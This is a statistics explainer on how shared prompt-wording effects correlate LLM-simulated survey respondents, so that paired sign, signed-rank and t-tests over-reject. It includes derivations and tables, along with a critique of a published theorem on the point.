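# Why sign tests over-reject when simulated respondents share a prompt perturbation, and how permutation tests correct it

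## What do the standard paired tests assume about simulated respondents?

In a simulated survey, a large language model answers in place of people. The researcher tells the model to reply as a particular person, asks it a question, and repeats this with many other descriptions of people. *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions (NIM), attributes interest in the method to the problems of ordinary consumer surveys, which are costly and slow and draw fewer replies than they used to. Companies already use simulated customers. US Bank has tested messages on them before launch, and the retailer Target tests products and promotions on them, according to *Synthetic customers earn their stripes*, from the consultancy Bain.

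A researcher who cares only about the simulated population, and not about whether its answers resemble those of real people, still needs a way to decide whether it prefers one message to another. The usual tools are the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Helm and Priebe (2026) argue in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* that neither suits this kind of data, because of an assumption both tests make about how respondents relate to one another.

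### The design of the survey

Helm and Priebe's running example compares sneakers with boots. Each simulated respondent is a language model with its own system prompt, an instruction it receives before any question. The prompt describes a shopper by age, gender, occupation, income bracket and marital status (one is a single, 59-year-old professor with a high income) and allows only "Yes" or "No" answers. The respondent reads a remark by a customer who wants to buy sneakers, which is message A, and answers whether it would be interested in that product. In a separate query, it answers the same question about boots, message B. The remarks are deliberately plain so that neither product benefits from a longer or better-written pitch.

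A single remark per product is not enough, because language models react to wording as well as to meaning. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment with moral dilemmas in which other researchers reversed many of the models' moral preferences by changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". In a survey with one sentence about sneakers and one about boots, an apparent preference for boots might only be a preference for how that sentence is worded. Researchers therefore write each message in several prompt versions, wordings meant to say the same thing, and average over them. In the example, "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" and "I'm looking to purchase some new trainers" are two versions of the same message. The researcher has to decide which wordings count as equivalent, because nothing outside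 the survey settles it.

A language model picks its words at random according to probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable word. At 1.0, the setting in Helm and Priebe's survey, a respondent whose probability of "Yes" is 0.6 answers "Yes" about six times in ten. Most researchers reach a model through its maker's interface and see the answer but not its probability, so they estimate the probability by repeating the query. Each repetition with the same respondent and the same version is a replicate.

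The design has N respondents, M versions of each message and R replicates. With N = 50, M = 5 and R = 5, every respondent answers 25 times about each message, and the whole survey takes 2,500 queries. The analyst then computes one number for each respondent, the respondent-level difference D_i, which is the share of "Yes" answers to message A minus the share of "Yes" answers to message B. Here is the calculation for six invented respondents.

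| Respondent | "Yes" to A (of 25) | "Yes" to B (of 25) | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 13 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 22 | 20 | +0.08 |
| 5 | 7 | 11 | −0.16 |
| 6 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

### The vocabulary of testing

Even if the two messages were equally attractive, the D_i would hardly ever average exactly zero. Analysts use a hypothesis test to judge whether the observed imbalance is larger than chance would plausibly produce. They start from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. In Helm and Priebe's survey, the null hypothesis is that the expected difference between the messages, over the population of respondents, is zero.

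The p-value measures how well the data fit the null hypothesis. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the American Statistical Association's position, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The statement explicitly rejects reading it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a chosen level, usually 5%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this level is part of the study's design and must be set before the data come in, whereas the p-value is calculated from the data.

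A test's size is the probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis. Its power is the probability that it rejects a false one, which depends on how large the real effect is. The level is the maximum size the test is meant to have, so a test with a 5% level should reject in at most 5% of surveys where the null hypothesis is true. A test over-rejects if its size is higher than its level.

### The sign test

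The sign test uses only which message each respondent favours. The analyst computes D_i for every respondent, drops those with a difference of exactly zero, such as respondent 6 in the table, who answered "Yes" to everything, and counts the positive differences to get S. If the null hypothesis holds, each remaining respondent is as likely to favour A as B, so S should behave like the number of heads in N tosses of a fair coin, where N is now the number of remaining respondents. The binomial distribution then gives the p-value.

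Suppose 50 respondents remain and 36 of them favour A. The probability of getting 36 or more heads in 50 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.0013. Since 36 respondents favouring B would have been just as surprising, the researcher doubles this probability to get a two-sided p-value of about 0.003. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level, and the researcher reports that the simulated population prefers sneakers.

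Before computers, analysts looked such results up in tables like those in Dixon and Mood's *The Statistical Sign Test* (1946), which cover up to 100 pairs. Pitman's *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference* gives a rule for mental calculation. For a two-sided result to be significant at the 5% level, the larger group must reach about N/2 + √N + ½. For 50 respondents this is 32.6, so at least 33 must agree.

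In the same example, the size of the test is about 3.3%, which is the chance that a fair coin lands on the same side, heads or tails, at least 33 times in 50 tosses. (A cut-off of 32 would raise the size to 6.5%, above the level, and no cut-off in between is possible because S is a whole number.) If each respondent has a 70% chance of favouring A, the test detects this preference in about 78% of surveys. With 20 respondents, the cut-off is 15 and the power drops to about 42%. Adding respondents increases power, and simulated respondents cost almost nothing, so a researcher who uses this test has every reason to add more.

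### The signed-rank test

The sign test ignores magnitudes, so it treats a respondent who leans to A by 0.04 the same as one who leans to A by 0.60. Frank Wilcoxon's 1945 test partly accounts for magnitude. The analyst again drops the zeros, then ranks the remaining D_i by absolute size, starting with 1 for the smallest. In the table, the absolute differences 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20 receive ranks 1 to 5. The respondents who favour A hold ranks 2, 3 and 5, which sum to 10, and those who favour B hold ranks 1 and 4, which sum to 5. The test statistic is one of these sums, here 10.

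To obtain a p-value, the analyst compares that sum with the sums that coin tosses would produce. Each rank goes to A or B with equal probability, so five ranks can fall in 2⁵ = 32 equally likely ways. The split is at least as uneven as 10 to 5 in 20 of them, so the p-value is 20/32 = 0.625. For larger surveys, a normal curve approximates the distribution of the sum well.

Yes/no surveys produce many ties. With 25 answers per message, D_i can only be a multiple of 0.04, so many of the 50 respondents will share the same absolute difference. Tied respondents usually each get the average of the ranks they occupy together. Pitman regards this as harmless when there are few ties, but when there are many he advises recalculating the distribution instead of using the printed table.

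Because the signed-rank test uses magnitudes, it also assumes that the D_i are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, meaning that a difference of +0.20 is as likely as one of −0.20, and likewise for every other size. Otherwise large ranks could pile up on one side even though positive and negative differences are equally common. *The Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, a university workbook from Bath MASH, teaches students to justify symmetry before they apply the test. Symmetry is well justified when two messages are interchangeable in every respect, because swapping the labels A and B turns each D_i into −D_i and should change nothing else. If the null hypothesis is only that the average difference is zero, the D_i need not be symmetric.

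The sign test and the signed-rank test can give very different results on the 36-of-50 survey. If each of the 36 respondents leans to A by 0.07 and each of the other 14 leans to B by 0.18, the differences average exactly zero (36 × 0.07 = 14 × 0.18 = 2.52). The sign test still gives a p-value of 0.003 because, as Pitman points out, it concerns the median, and the median respondent leans to A. In the signed-rank test, the 36 small differences share ranks 1 to 36, which sum to 666, and the 14 large ones share ranks 37 to 50, which sum to 609. These sums are nearly equal, so the p-value is about 0.8. Both tests are calculated correctly, and they would not disagree in this way if the distribution were symmetric, because the mean and median would then coincide. Without that symmetry, a researcher who wants to know about the average difference cannot assume that a count of signs measures it.

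### Independent differences

Only the signed-rank test requires symmetry, but both tests require the differences D_1, …, D_N to be independent. Minitab's documentation page *Data considerations for 1-Sample Sign* describes independence as the requirement that one observation not provide information about another. In the survey, once the overall odds are known, learning that respondent 7 favoured sneakers should not help anyone guess what respondent 8 favoured.

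The tests require independence only between respondents. A respondent's answers about sneakers and boots are usually correlated, since some simulated shoppers say "Yes" to nearly everything, but the subtraction removes much of the effect of that tendency. The 50 answers behind a single D_i don't have to be independent either, because the tests use only the difference. The differences also don't have to be normally distributed, which is the main reason analysts choose these tests over the t-test.

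Independence enters the sign test through the spread of S. Write I_i = 1 if respondent i favours A and I_i = 0 if not, so that S is the sum of the I_i. Under the null hypothesis each I_i is a fair coin toss, with mean ½ and variance ½ × ½ = ¼. The variance of a sum consists of the separate variances plus a term for every pair of respondents:

Var(S) = Σ Var(I_i) + 2 Σ Cov(I_i, I_k), where the second sum runs over all pairs i < k.

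The covariance Cov(I_i, I_k) is positive if respondents i and k tend to favour the same message, negative if they tend to favour opposite ones, and zero if they are independent. Fifty respondents form 1,225 pairs. The sign test sets all 1,225 covariances to zero, and what remains is

Var(S) = N × ¼ = N/4.

For N = 50 the variance is 12.5, so the standard deviation, its square root, is about 3.5. The count of 36 in the worked example is remarkable because it is 11 above the expected 25, or 3.1 standard deviations. Pitman's cut-off uses the same standard deviation. Its N/2 is the expected count, √N is roughly 1.96 standard deviations of √N/2 each, and the final ½ corrects for S taking only whole-number values.

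The signed-rank test weights each coin toss by its rank. Rank k contributes k if the difference favors A and 0 otherwise, so its variance is k²/4. Adding these variances over all N ranks, again without covariance terms, gives N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24 when no two differences tie. This formula depends on zero covariances, just as the sign test's N/4 does.

Statisticians call both tests non-parametric because neither requires the differences to follow a particular curve, but both still make assumptions. Greenland and colleagues argue that a p-value tests every assumption used to calculate it at once, and that a very small one doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The 0.003 in the example is therefore evidence against the combined claim that the simulated shoppers have no preference between sneakers and boots and that all 1,225 covariances are zero. To read it as evidence of a preference, the researcher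 needs separate grounds for believing that the covariances are zero.

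## When does a change of wording correlate the respondents?

Simulated shoppers never see each other's answers, but they all read the same messages. If one version of the sneaker message attracts extra "Yes" answers, it may attract them from all 50 respondents at once. This shift harms a sign test only if the respondents share it and it remains after subtracting the answers to message B from the answers to message A.

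### Evidence that harmless rewording moves answers

*Testing for LLM response differences* (Acharyya, Priebe and Helm, 2025) reports an experiment in which LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, was asked two questions about the statistician Ronald Fisher 168,700 times each. The first was "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and the second was "R.A. Fisher was a statistician. Was he a great man?" The model answered "Yes" to the first about 87.0% of the time and to the second about 94.8% of the time. With that many repetitions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.1 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the 7.8-point gap.

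The dots may not explain all of it either. The paper's introduction ends both questions with "Was he great?", and only the caption beside the results has "a great man" in the second. If the caption is right, the experiment changed the wording as well as the dots, and one could argue that a great statistician need not be a great man.

Acharyya and colleagues also ran a standard significance test on samples of various sizes. The p-values were as expected when they compared the first question with itself, but moved closer to zero as the samples grew when they compared it with the reworded question. They describe such rejections as statistically but not operationally significant. The two wordings do produce different answers, but knowing this is of no use to somebody who regards them as the same question.

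The same sensitivity appears in survey questions. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, conducted 167,400 interviews with nine models, using 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each question 25 times in its original form and 25 times with each of several changes, including typos, synonyms and paraphrases. Paraphrasing changed the answers of all nine models. The two most robust models often reproduced their original distribution of answers exactly for more than half of the questions, while the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, did so for fewer than 5% on average. Exact reproduction is a strict criterion, though, because a model that answers at random will seldom produce the same distribution twice even when the question is unchanged, and Rupprecht and colleagues found that smaller models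 answer more randomly. The models also answered without assigned personas, so the study cannot show whether a rewording shifts different respondents' answers together.

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, came closer to that question. They had 13 small models fill in personality questionnaires as five people. For each person, they used five equivalent wordings of the description, the task instruction and the questionnaire item, and five equivalent sets of symbols for the answer options. They read the models' answer probabilities directly, which removes sampling noise. On the main questionnaire, answers to two equivalent prompts differed by roughly half a point to one point on a five-point scale.

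They then calculated how much of the variation across all five people each component explained. A rewording that pushed some people's answers up and others' down by the same amount would explain very little. For a substantial share of items, the four harmless components still explained more than the differences between the five people did, which suggests that much of the shift was shared. But most of the shift came from the task instruction and the option symbols, which Helm and Priebe hold fixed in their survey. Rewording the item, the nearest equivalent of their prompt versions, usually had a smaller effect.

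Other studies of survey simulation report mixed effects of rewording. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) reports that models without special training gave substantially different answer distributions when GPT-5 rephrased the prompts, and that fine-tuned models were steadier. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, found that rewording barely changed how accurately models predict survey results, and *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports a similar result for the instruction to answer as a described person. Both 2026 papers measured error against real surveys, averaged over many questions. This average can stay almost the same when a rewording brings some answers closer to the human result and takes others further away. A comparison of two messages rests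 on a single question, so changes on different questions cannot offset each other.

### A model with a shared and an individual shift

Helm and Priebe's statistical model describes the effect of wording on the logit scale. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). It is zero at p = 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit, so after any shift it still converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. In the R.A. Fisher experiment, the probabilities 0.870 and 0.948 have logits of 1.9 and 2.9, a shift of one unit. The same shift would take a respondent from 0.50 to 0.73.

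Each respondent i has a baseline probability p_i of answering "Yes", which the model draws from a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Depending on its two parameters, most respondents may sit near the middle or most may answer nearly always "Yes" or nearly always "No". Version j of a message then shifts the baseline:

logit(p_ij^A) = logit(p_i) + u_j + ε_ij

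logit(p_ij^B) = logit(p_i) + β₁ + u_j + ε_ij

The term β₁ is the real difference between the messages, and it is zero under the null hypothesis. The shift u_j is the same for every respondent, whereas ε_ij is the effect of version j on respondent i alone. Each replicate is a Bernoulli draw that gives "Yes" with probability p_ij.

Both shifts follow normal distributions with mean zero. The variance of u_j is ρ/γ and that of ε_ij is (1 − ρ)/γ, so their sum has variance 1/γ, and wording matters more when γ is small. At γ = 1 the standard deviation is one logit, about the size of the R.A. Fisher shift, and at γ = 0.25 it is two logits. ρ is the fraction of this variance that all respondents share. At ρ = 0 a version's effect on one shopper is independent of its effect on the next, and at ρ = 1 it moves every shopper by the same number of logits. Helm and Priebe's estimates of ρ are above zero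 for every model they could fit.

Statisticians have long made the same division in generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores among sources such as raters and tasks. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the theory to language models that grade written answers. One component of the variance comes from prompts that make the model harsher or more lenient towards every answer, and another comes from prompts that change how the answers rank. Harshness matters to a researcher who needs absolute scores, but not to one who only ranks answers that the model graded under the same prompts, because it lowers all their scores equally.

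### Why the shift cancels in the published equations

The same thing happens in Helm and Priebe's equations. The terms u_j and ε_ij are identical in both lines, so when β₁ = 0 the probabilities p_ij^A and p_ij^B are equal for every respondent and every version. A version that raises the whole population's interest in sneakers raises its interest in boots by the same amount.

Given the probabilities the model has drawn, a respondent's answers to A and to B are independent draws from the same set of probabilities. Exchanging the two sets of answers does not change their distribution, so D_i is symmetric around zero. Different respondents' answers are also independent given the probabilities, so the signs that remain after the analyst drops the zeros are independent tosses of a fair coin. This is true for any values of the shifts, so it stays true when they vary at random. The sign test is therefore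 valid under these equations however large ρ is, and so is the signed-rank test if the analyst computes its exact distribution from the observed ranks, including ties.

Helm and Priebe's Theorem 1 contradicts this. It states that under the same equations the size of the sign test exceeds its level whenever ρ is above zero and there are at least two respondents. In their proof, they correctly note that u_j makes the probabilities p_ij of different respondents covary. They then assume that the differences D_i covary too, without accounting for the subtraction, which removes u_j. Their proof of the next theorem, which concerns the permutation test, relies on the equality of p_ij^A and p_ij^B that they overlook in Theorem 1.

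Ties complicate this a little. The proof counts positive differences among all N respondents, including those who tie with a difference of zero. A shared shift towards "Yes" brings everybody closer to answering "Yes" every time, which makes ties more common across the whole population. The indicators of a positive difference therefore covary slightly, even in the published equations. This covariance comes only from the number of ties, and it disappears once the analyst drops the ties.

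The theorem is also too broad because a two-sided sign test with two respondents can never reject at the 5% level, whatever the value of ρ. Its smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

None of this makes the practical warning wrong. In Helm and Priebe's simulations, the sign test over-rejects when ρ is above zero and rejects at the correct rate when ρ is zero. The published equations cannot produce that pattern, so the simulations presumably drew separate shifts for the two messages. No amended version of the paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

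### Where the correlation comes from

Separate shifts are also what the actual survey calls for. Helm and Priebe had a language model write 50 versions of the sneaker message and 25 versions of the boots message, without pairing them. To create a case where the null hypothesis is true, they split the sneaker versions into two halves and treated one half as message A and the other as message B. "Can you show me some sneakers to buy?" may land in one half and "I'm in the mood to buy trainers" in the other. Version 3 of A then has no special relation to version 3 of B, and each needs its own shifts:

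logit(p_ij^A) = logit(p_i) + u_j^A + ε_ij^A

logit(p_ij^B) = logit(p_i) + u_j^B + ε_ij^B

Suppose the shared shifts average +0.3 logits across message A's versions and −0.2 across message B's. The table compares this case with one where matched versions shift both messages by +0.3. It leaves out individual shifts and the randomness of single answers.

| Baseline p_i | Matched: A and B | Difference | Unmatched: A and B | Difference |
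|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.367 and 0.367 | 0 | 0.367 and 0.260 | +0.107 |
| 0.50 | 0.574 and 0.574 | 0 | 0.574 and 0.450 | +0.124 |
| 0.80 | 0.844 and 0.844 | 0 | 0.844 and 0.766 | +0.078 |

With unmatched versions, all three respondents lean towards A, although both messages offer sneakers. Before the versions are drawn, each respondent is still equally likely to favour either half, so the sign test's assumption of a fair coin holds, but its assumption of independence fails. If respondent 7 favours A, then A probably received the more appealing wordings, so respondent 8 will probably favour A too.

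Matching the versions is not always enough to prevent this. A researcher might write "I'm in the mood to buy" in front of both products, and the phrase might suit casual shoes better than boots. The differences then contain u_j^A − u_j^B, the part of the shift that the two messages do not share. If the two shifts have equal variance and a correlation of c, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − c) times that of a single shift. This factor is 2 for unrelated versions (c = 0), 0.4 for c = 0.8, and zero for c = 1.

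Bang and colleagues use the same arithmetic to correct a model's survey predictions. They subtract the model's error on a related question with a known true answer from the prediction they want to improve. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the corrected prediction is as accurate as one from 2.5 times as many real respondents. If the correlation is below 0.5, the subtraction adds more error than it removes.

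In practice, errors tend to cancel only in part. *Wrong Together* (2026) compares simulated survey results with real ones in several countries and finds that 58% of the variance of the errors was common to all the simulators. About two thirds of this common part was the same in every country, so it cancelled in comparisons between countries. The rest, 21% of the original variance, still affected every simulator alike. Those errors were shared by simulators rather than respondents, but a message test faces the same risk if a wording suits one product more than the other.

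Whether the respondents count as correlated also depends on the researcher's question. A researcher who cares only about the five sneaker sentences and five boots sentences in the survey can treat their shifts as fixed. Given those sentences, the respondents are independent, and a small p-value correctly indicates that the population leans towards one set. The respondents are correlated when the researcher treats the sentences as a few of the many that would have served equally well and wants a conclusion about sneakers and boots in general. Kishore similarly notes that repeated runs of a single prompt support conclusions only about that prompt.

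### How strong the correlation is

For separately drawn versions, a linear approximation gives the correlation r between two respondents' differences. It treats each answer as a measurement of the respondent's logit with noise variance v. If the probability of "Yes" is p, the answer has variance p(1 − p), and a small shift in the logit changes p by about p(1 − p) times the shift. Dividing the variance by the square of this factor gives v = 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 11 at p = 0.9.

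Averaging over M versions divides the variance of both kinds of shift by M. Averaging over M × R answers divides the noise by MR. The subtraction of B from A then doubles everything, because the two messages have separate shifts and separate answers. The variance of D_i, in logit units, has three parts:

- shared shift: 2ρ/(γM)
- individual shifts: 2(1 − ρ)/(γM)
- noise in the replicates: 2v/(MR)

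Two respondents have only the shared shift in common, so the covariance of their differences is 2ρ/(γM). The correlation is this covariance divided by the whole variance:

r = (2ρ/(γM)) / (2/(γM) + 2v/(MR)) = ρ / (1 + γv/R)

With ρ = 0.5, γ = 1, v = 4, five versions and five replicates, the three parts are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.32, so r is 0.20/0.72, or about 0.28. The shared part has a standard deviation of 0.45 logits, so the gap of 0.5 in the table above is not unusual. In a survey with that gap, the wording alone would lead about three quarters of the respondents to favour A.

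The number of versions M cancels out of the formula. More versions bring the shared shift closer to zero, but they shrink the individual shifts and the noise at the same rate. The differences D_i therefore get smaller but remain as likely as before to share a sign, and the sign test uses only their signs.

More replicates make the correlation stronger, as the next table shows for ρ = 0.5 and v = 4.

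| Replicates R | r at γ = 1 | r at γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| no limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With one replicate, the randomness of single answers hides much of the shared shift. Repeating the queries reduces that randomness but doesn't change the wordings, so r rises towards ρ. A researcher who repeats every query 20 times to get cleaner data will measure the quirks of these particular wordings more precisely, much as larger samples in the R.A. Fisher experiment gave stronger evidence of an irrelevant difference.

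The formula is approximate. The logit curve is nearly straight over small shifts but not over shifts of two logits, so the column for γ = 0.25 is rough. Because respondents also differ in v, the denominator for a pair with values v_i and v_k becomes √((1 + γv_i/R)(1 + γv_k/R)), which makes the correlation weaker for shoppers who nearly always give the same answer.

The formula does not include the number of respondents, so going from 50 respondents to 100 leaves r unchanged but raises the number of correlated pairs from 1,225 to 4,950.

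## How far do the sign test and signed-rank test over-reject?

The sign test treats the covariances as zero, and the amount it over-rejects as a result depends on the number of pairs and on how large each covariance is for a given correlation r between two respondents' differences.

### The covariance of two signs

Suppose the differences D_i are jointly normal, with mean zero, equal variances and the same correlation r between any two respondents. This describes respondents who give a mixture of answers fairly well, because an average of many answers is roughly normal, but it describes respondents who nearly always say "Yes" poorly.

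Take two respondents and scale their differences to have variance 1. Two independent standard normal variables, X and Y, are enough to build both:

D_1 = X

D_2 = rX + √(1 − r²) Y

Now plot X and Y as a point on a plane. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so its probability of falling in a given wedge is the wedge's angle divided by 360°. Respondent 1 favours A if the point lies on one side of a line through the origin, and respondent 2 does so if it lies on one side of a second line. Both favour A where these two half-planes overlap. With r = 0 the lines are perpendicular and the overlap is a quarter of the circle. A positive r widens the overlap by arcsin(r), the angle whose sine is r. In radians, where the full circle is 2π, this gives

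P(both favour A) = ¼ + arcsin(r)/(2π).

The covariance of two indicators is the probability that both equal 1, minus the product of their separate probabilities, which is ½ × ½ = ¼. Therefore

Cov(I_i, I_k) = arcsin(r)/(2π).

For r = 0.1, the angle grows from 90° to 95.7° and the probability that both respondents favour A rises from 25% to 26.6%, a change too small to notice by looking at just two respondents.

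### The variance of the count

N respondents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair's covariance enters the variance twice. Adding them to the N/4 that independence would give yields

Var(S) = N/4 + N(N − 1) arcsin(r)/(2π) = (N/4)[1 + (N − 1)(2/π) arcsin r].

With 50 respondents and r = 0.1, the individual variances contribute 12.5 to the variance of S, and the covariances of the 1,225 pairs contribute 39.1. The total of 51.6 is about four times the variance the sign test assumes, so the standard deviation of S is 7.2 instead of 3.5.

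The test still rejects when S is 33 or more, or 17 or fewer, because it uses the smaller standard deviation to set these cut-offs. A count of 33 is 8 above the expected 25, which is 2.3 times the smaller standard deviation but only 1.1 times the correct one. By the normal approximation, S is at least that far from 25 in about 30% of surveys. A correct upper cut-off would be about 40. The survey in which 36 of 50 respondents favoured sneakers had a p-value of 0.003 under independence, but the p-value is about 0.15 if r is 0.1.

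Helm and Priebe end their proof of Theorem 1 by inferring over-rejection from the larger variance, but a larger variance alone doesn't guarantee over-rejection. If S were always either 18 or 32, its variance would be 49, nearly four times 12.5, and the test would never reject. The inference also requires some knowledge of the shape of the distribution. For normal differences with equal correlation, Cai (2021) proves in *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* that the size exceeds the level for any positive r, any level below 25% and two or more observations.

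The result holds even for two observations because Cai studies a randomised sign test. When the count lies exactly on the rejection boundary, this test rejects at random, with a probability chosen to make its size exactly 5% under independence. With two respondents, it rejects one time in ten when they agree. Independent respondents agree half the time, which gives 5%, but positively correlated respondents agree more often, so the test rejects more than 5% of the time. Few researchers would let a random number decide their result, and the ordinary sign test needs at least six respondents before it can reject at all.

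Cai also proves that the randomised test over-rejects even when only two of the observations are correlated. The effect is then very small. Among 50 respondents, two who always agreed would raise the variance only from 12.5 to 13. A shared prompt version has a much larger effect because it correlates all 1,225 pairs.

### An exact case

When r = ½, the distribution of S can be computed exactly. The shared part of each difference then has the same variance as the individual part, so we can write the differences as D_i = Z₀ + Z_i, where Z₀ is common to all respondents and Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_N are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean zero.

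Respondent i favours A if Z₀ is greater than −Z_i. Because the distribution is symmetric, −Z_i is another draw from it, so S counts how many of N such draws lie below Z₀. Z₀ is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 draws, so S is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to N.

We can now find the test's size by counting the values at which it rejects. With 10 respondents, it rejects at 0, 1, 9 and 10, which are 4 of the 11 possible values, or 36%. With 50 respondents, it rejects at 0 to 17 and 33 to 50, which are 36 of 51 values, or 71%. With 1,000 respondents, it rejects at 0 to 468 and 532 to 1,000, which are 938 of 1,001 values, or 94%.

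A stricter significance level hardly helps. At 0.1%, the cut-offs for 50 respondents move to 13 and 37, and the sign test still rejects a true null hypothesis in 28 of 51 cases, or 55%. In 2 of 51 cases, about 4%, all 50 respondents favour the same message, and the test gives a p-value of about two in a quadrillion.

### Why more respondents make it worse

The same split into a shared and an individual part works for any positive r:

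D_i = √r Z + √(1 − r) E_i

Here Z is the shared part, the E_i are independent, and all have variance 1. Once the researcher has chosen the wordings, Z is fixed for the whole survey, and every respondent favours A with the same probability p = Φ(Z√(r/(1 − r))), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. This probability equals ½ only if Z is zero.

As N grows, the share of respondents who favour A settles near p, just as the share of heads settles near the bias of a coin. Meanwhile the sign test tolerates less and less deviation from one half. It rejects if the share differs from ½ by more than about 1/√N, which is 14 percentage points for 50 respondents and 3 for 1,000. The test therefore avoids a false rejection only if p happens to fall within a band around ½ whose width shrinks towards zero. For large N,

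P(no rejection) ≈ 1.96 √((1 − r)/r) / √N.

Quadrupling the number of respondents halves the chance of not rejecting a true null hypothesis. With r = 0.1, this chance is about 19% for 1,000 respondents and 6% for 10,000.

The next table gives the size of the ordinary sign test at the 5% level, calculated by averaging the binomial rejection probability over all values of Z. The correlations 0.10 and 0.28 correspond to surveys with one and five replicates, respectively, when ρ = 0.5, γ = 1 and respondents answer "Yes" about 50% of the time.

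| Correlation r | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 6% | 46% |
| 0.10 | 7% | 31% | 81% |
| 0.28 | 20% | 55% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 36% | 71% | 94% |

Cai computed the size of the randomised version numerically and likewise found that it rises with the correlation and the number of observations. The column for 50 respondents agrees with the rejection rates of 0.5 to 0.7 that Helm and Priebe measured for most of their models.

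As the row for r = 0.01 shows, even a correlation small enough that a researcher could easily dismiss it produces a false positive in almost half of all surveys with 1,000 respondents, though it does little harm with 50.

Repeating the survey may not expose the error. If the researcher simulates another 1,000 shoppers but shows them the same sentences, Z keeps its value. The new respondents will then usually favour the same message as the first group, and the false result will appear to replicate. With newly written sentences, a false result would be equally likely to favour A or B.

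### Ranks give no protection

The signed-rank test, like the sign test, can be written as a count. The sum of the ranks that favour A equals the number of positive averages when differences are averaged over every pair of respondents, including each respondent paired with themselves. The difference with the larger absolute value decides the sign of a pair's average, so a respondent who favours A and holds rank k produces k positive averages, one alone and one with each of the k − 1 respondents who have smaller differences. In the earlier example, three of the five non-zero differences are positive and seven pairs of different respondents have positive averages, which gives the same total of 10 as the ranks.

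Statisticians call these Walsh averages, after John Walsh. In *Concerning the Effect of Intraclass Correlation on Certain Significance Tests* (1947), he tabulated how an equal correlation between all observations changes the significance levels of several standard tests.

Averaging two respondents removes some of their individual variation but none of the shared shift. Each average is half the sum of two differences. If two averages have no respondent in common, their correlation is 4r/(2 + 2r), or about 2r when r is small, so the covariance of their signs is about 2r/(2π) = r/π.

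For large N there are about N²/2 averages, and so about N⁴/4 ordered pairs of them, nearly all with no respondent in common. The covariances of these pairs add about N⁴r/(4π) to the variance, which under independence is N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24, or about N³/12. The added variance is therefore about (3/π)Nr times the variance under independence, compared with (2/π)Nr times for the sign test.

The t-test, which divides the average difference by its estimated standard error, over-rejects even more. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (N − 1)r, and the test ignores this increase. The test also estimates the standard error from the spread among the respondents, and a shift that moves them all equally doesn't change this spread. The estimate therefore includes only a fraction 1 − r of the variance of a single difference. Together, the two errors make the true variance of the average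 1 + Nr/(1 − r) times the estimated one, or about 1 + Nr times for small r.

| Test | Excess variance, small r and large N | Size at N = 50, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0.64 Nr | 31% |
| Signed-rank test | 0.95 Nr | 42% |
| t-test | Nr | 44% |

The sign test over-rejects less than the signed-rank test partly because its coarse cut-offs keep its size at 3.3% under independence. The randomised version, whose size under independence is exactly 5%, would reject in about 35% of these surveys.

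The factors 2/π and 3/π also measure how well the tests detect real effects. The relative efficiency of two tests compares how many observations each needs to detect the same small shift in the average. *Error-free milestones in error prone measurements* (2009) gives the efficiency of the signed-rank test relative to the t-test as 3/π, or 0.955, for normal differences. For the sign test the figure is 2/π, or 0.64. The factors match because, once the wordings are fixed, the shared shift moves the whole population of differences to one side, exactly as a real preference would, so the tests that are best at detecting a real preference are also best at detecting the shift.

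The sign test is therefore the least affected of the three when the differences are normal, but not for every distribution. The signed-rank test's efficiency relative to the sign test is 3/2 for the normal distribution and 3/4 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. If most respondents differed from the shared shift by very little and a few by a lot, the sign test would over-reject more than the signed-rank test. *Bayesian Rank-Based Hypothesis Testing for the Rank Sum Test* (2017) incorrectly gives the ratio as 3/2 for all distributions.

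### Earlier encounters with the problem

In *Effect of Dependence on the Level of Some One-Sample Tests* (1971), Gastwirth and Rubin examined serial correlation, in which each observation resembles the one before it. Cai credits them with showing that the sign test over-rejects in large, serially correlated samples. In *The Effect of Dependence on Chi-Squared and Empiric Distribution Tests of Fit* (1983), Gleser and Moore showed that a broad class of tests that check whether data follow a given distribution also reject a true null hypothesis too often under a condition of positive dependence.

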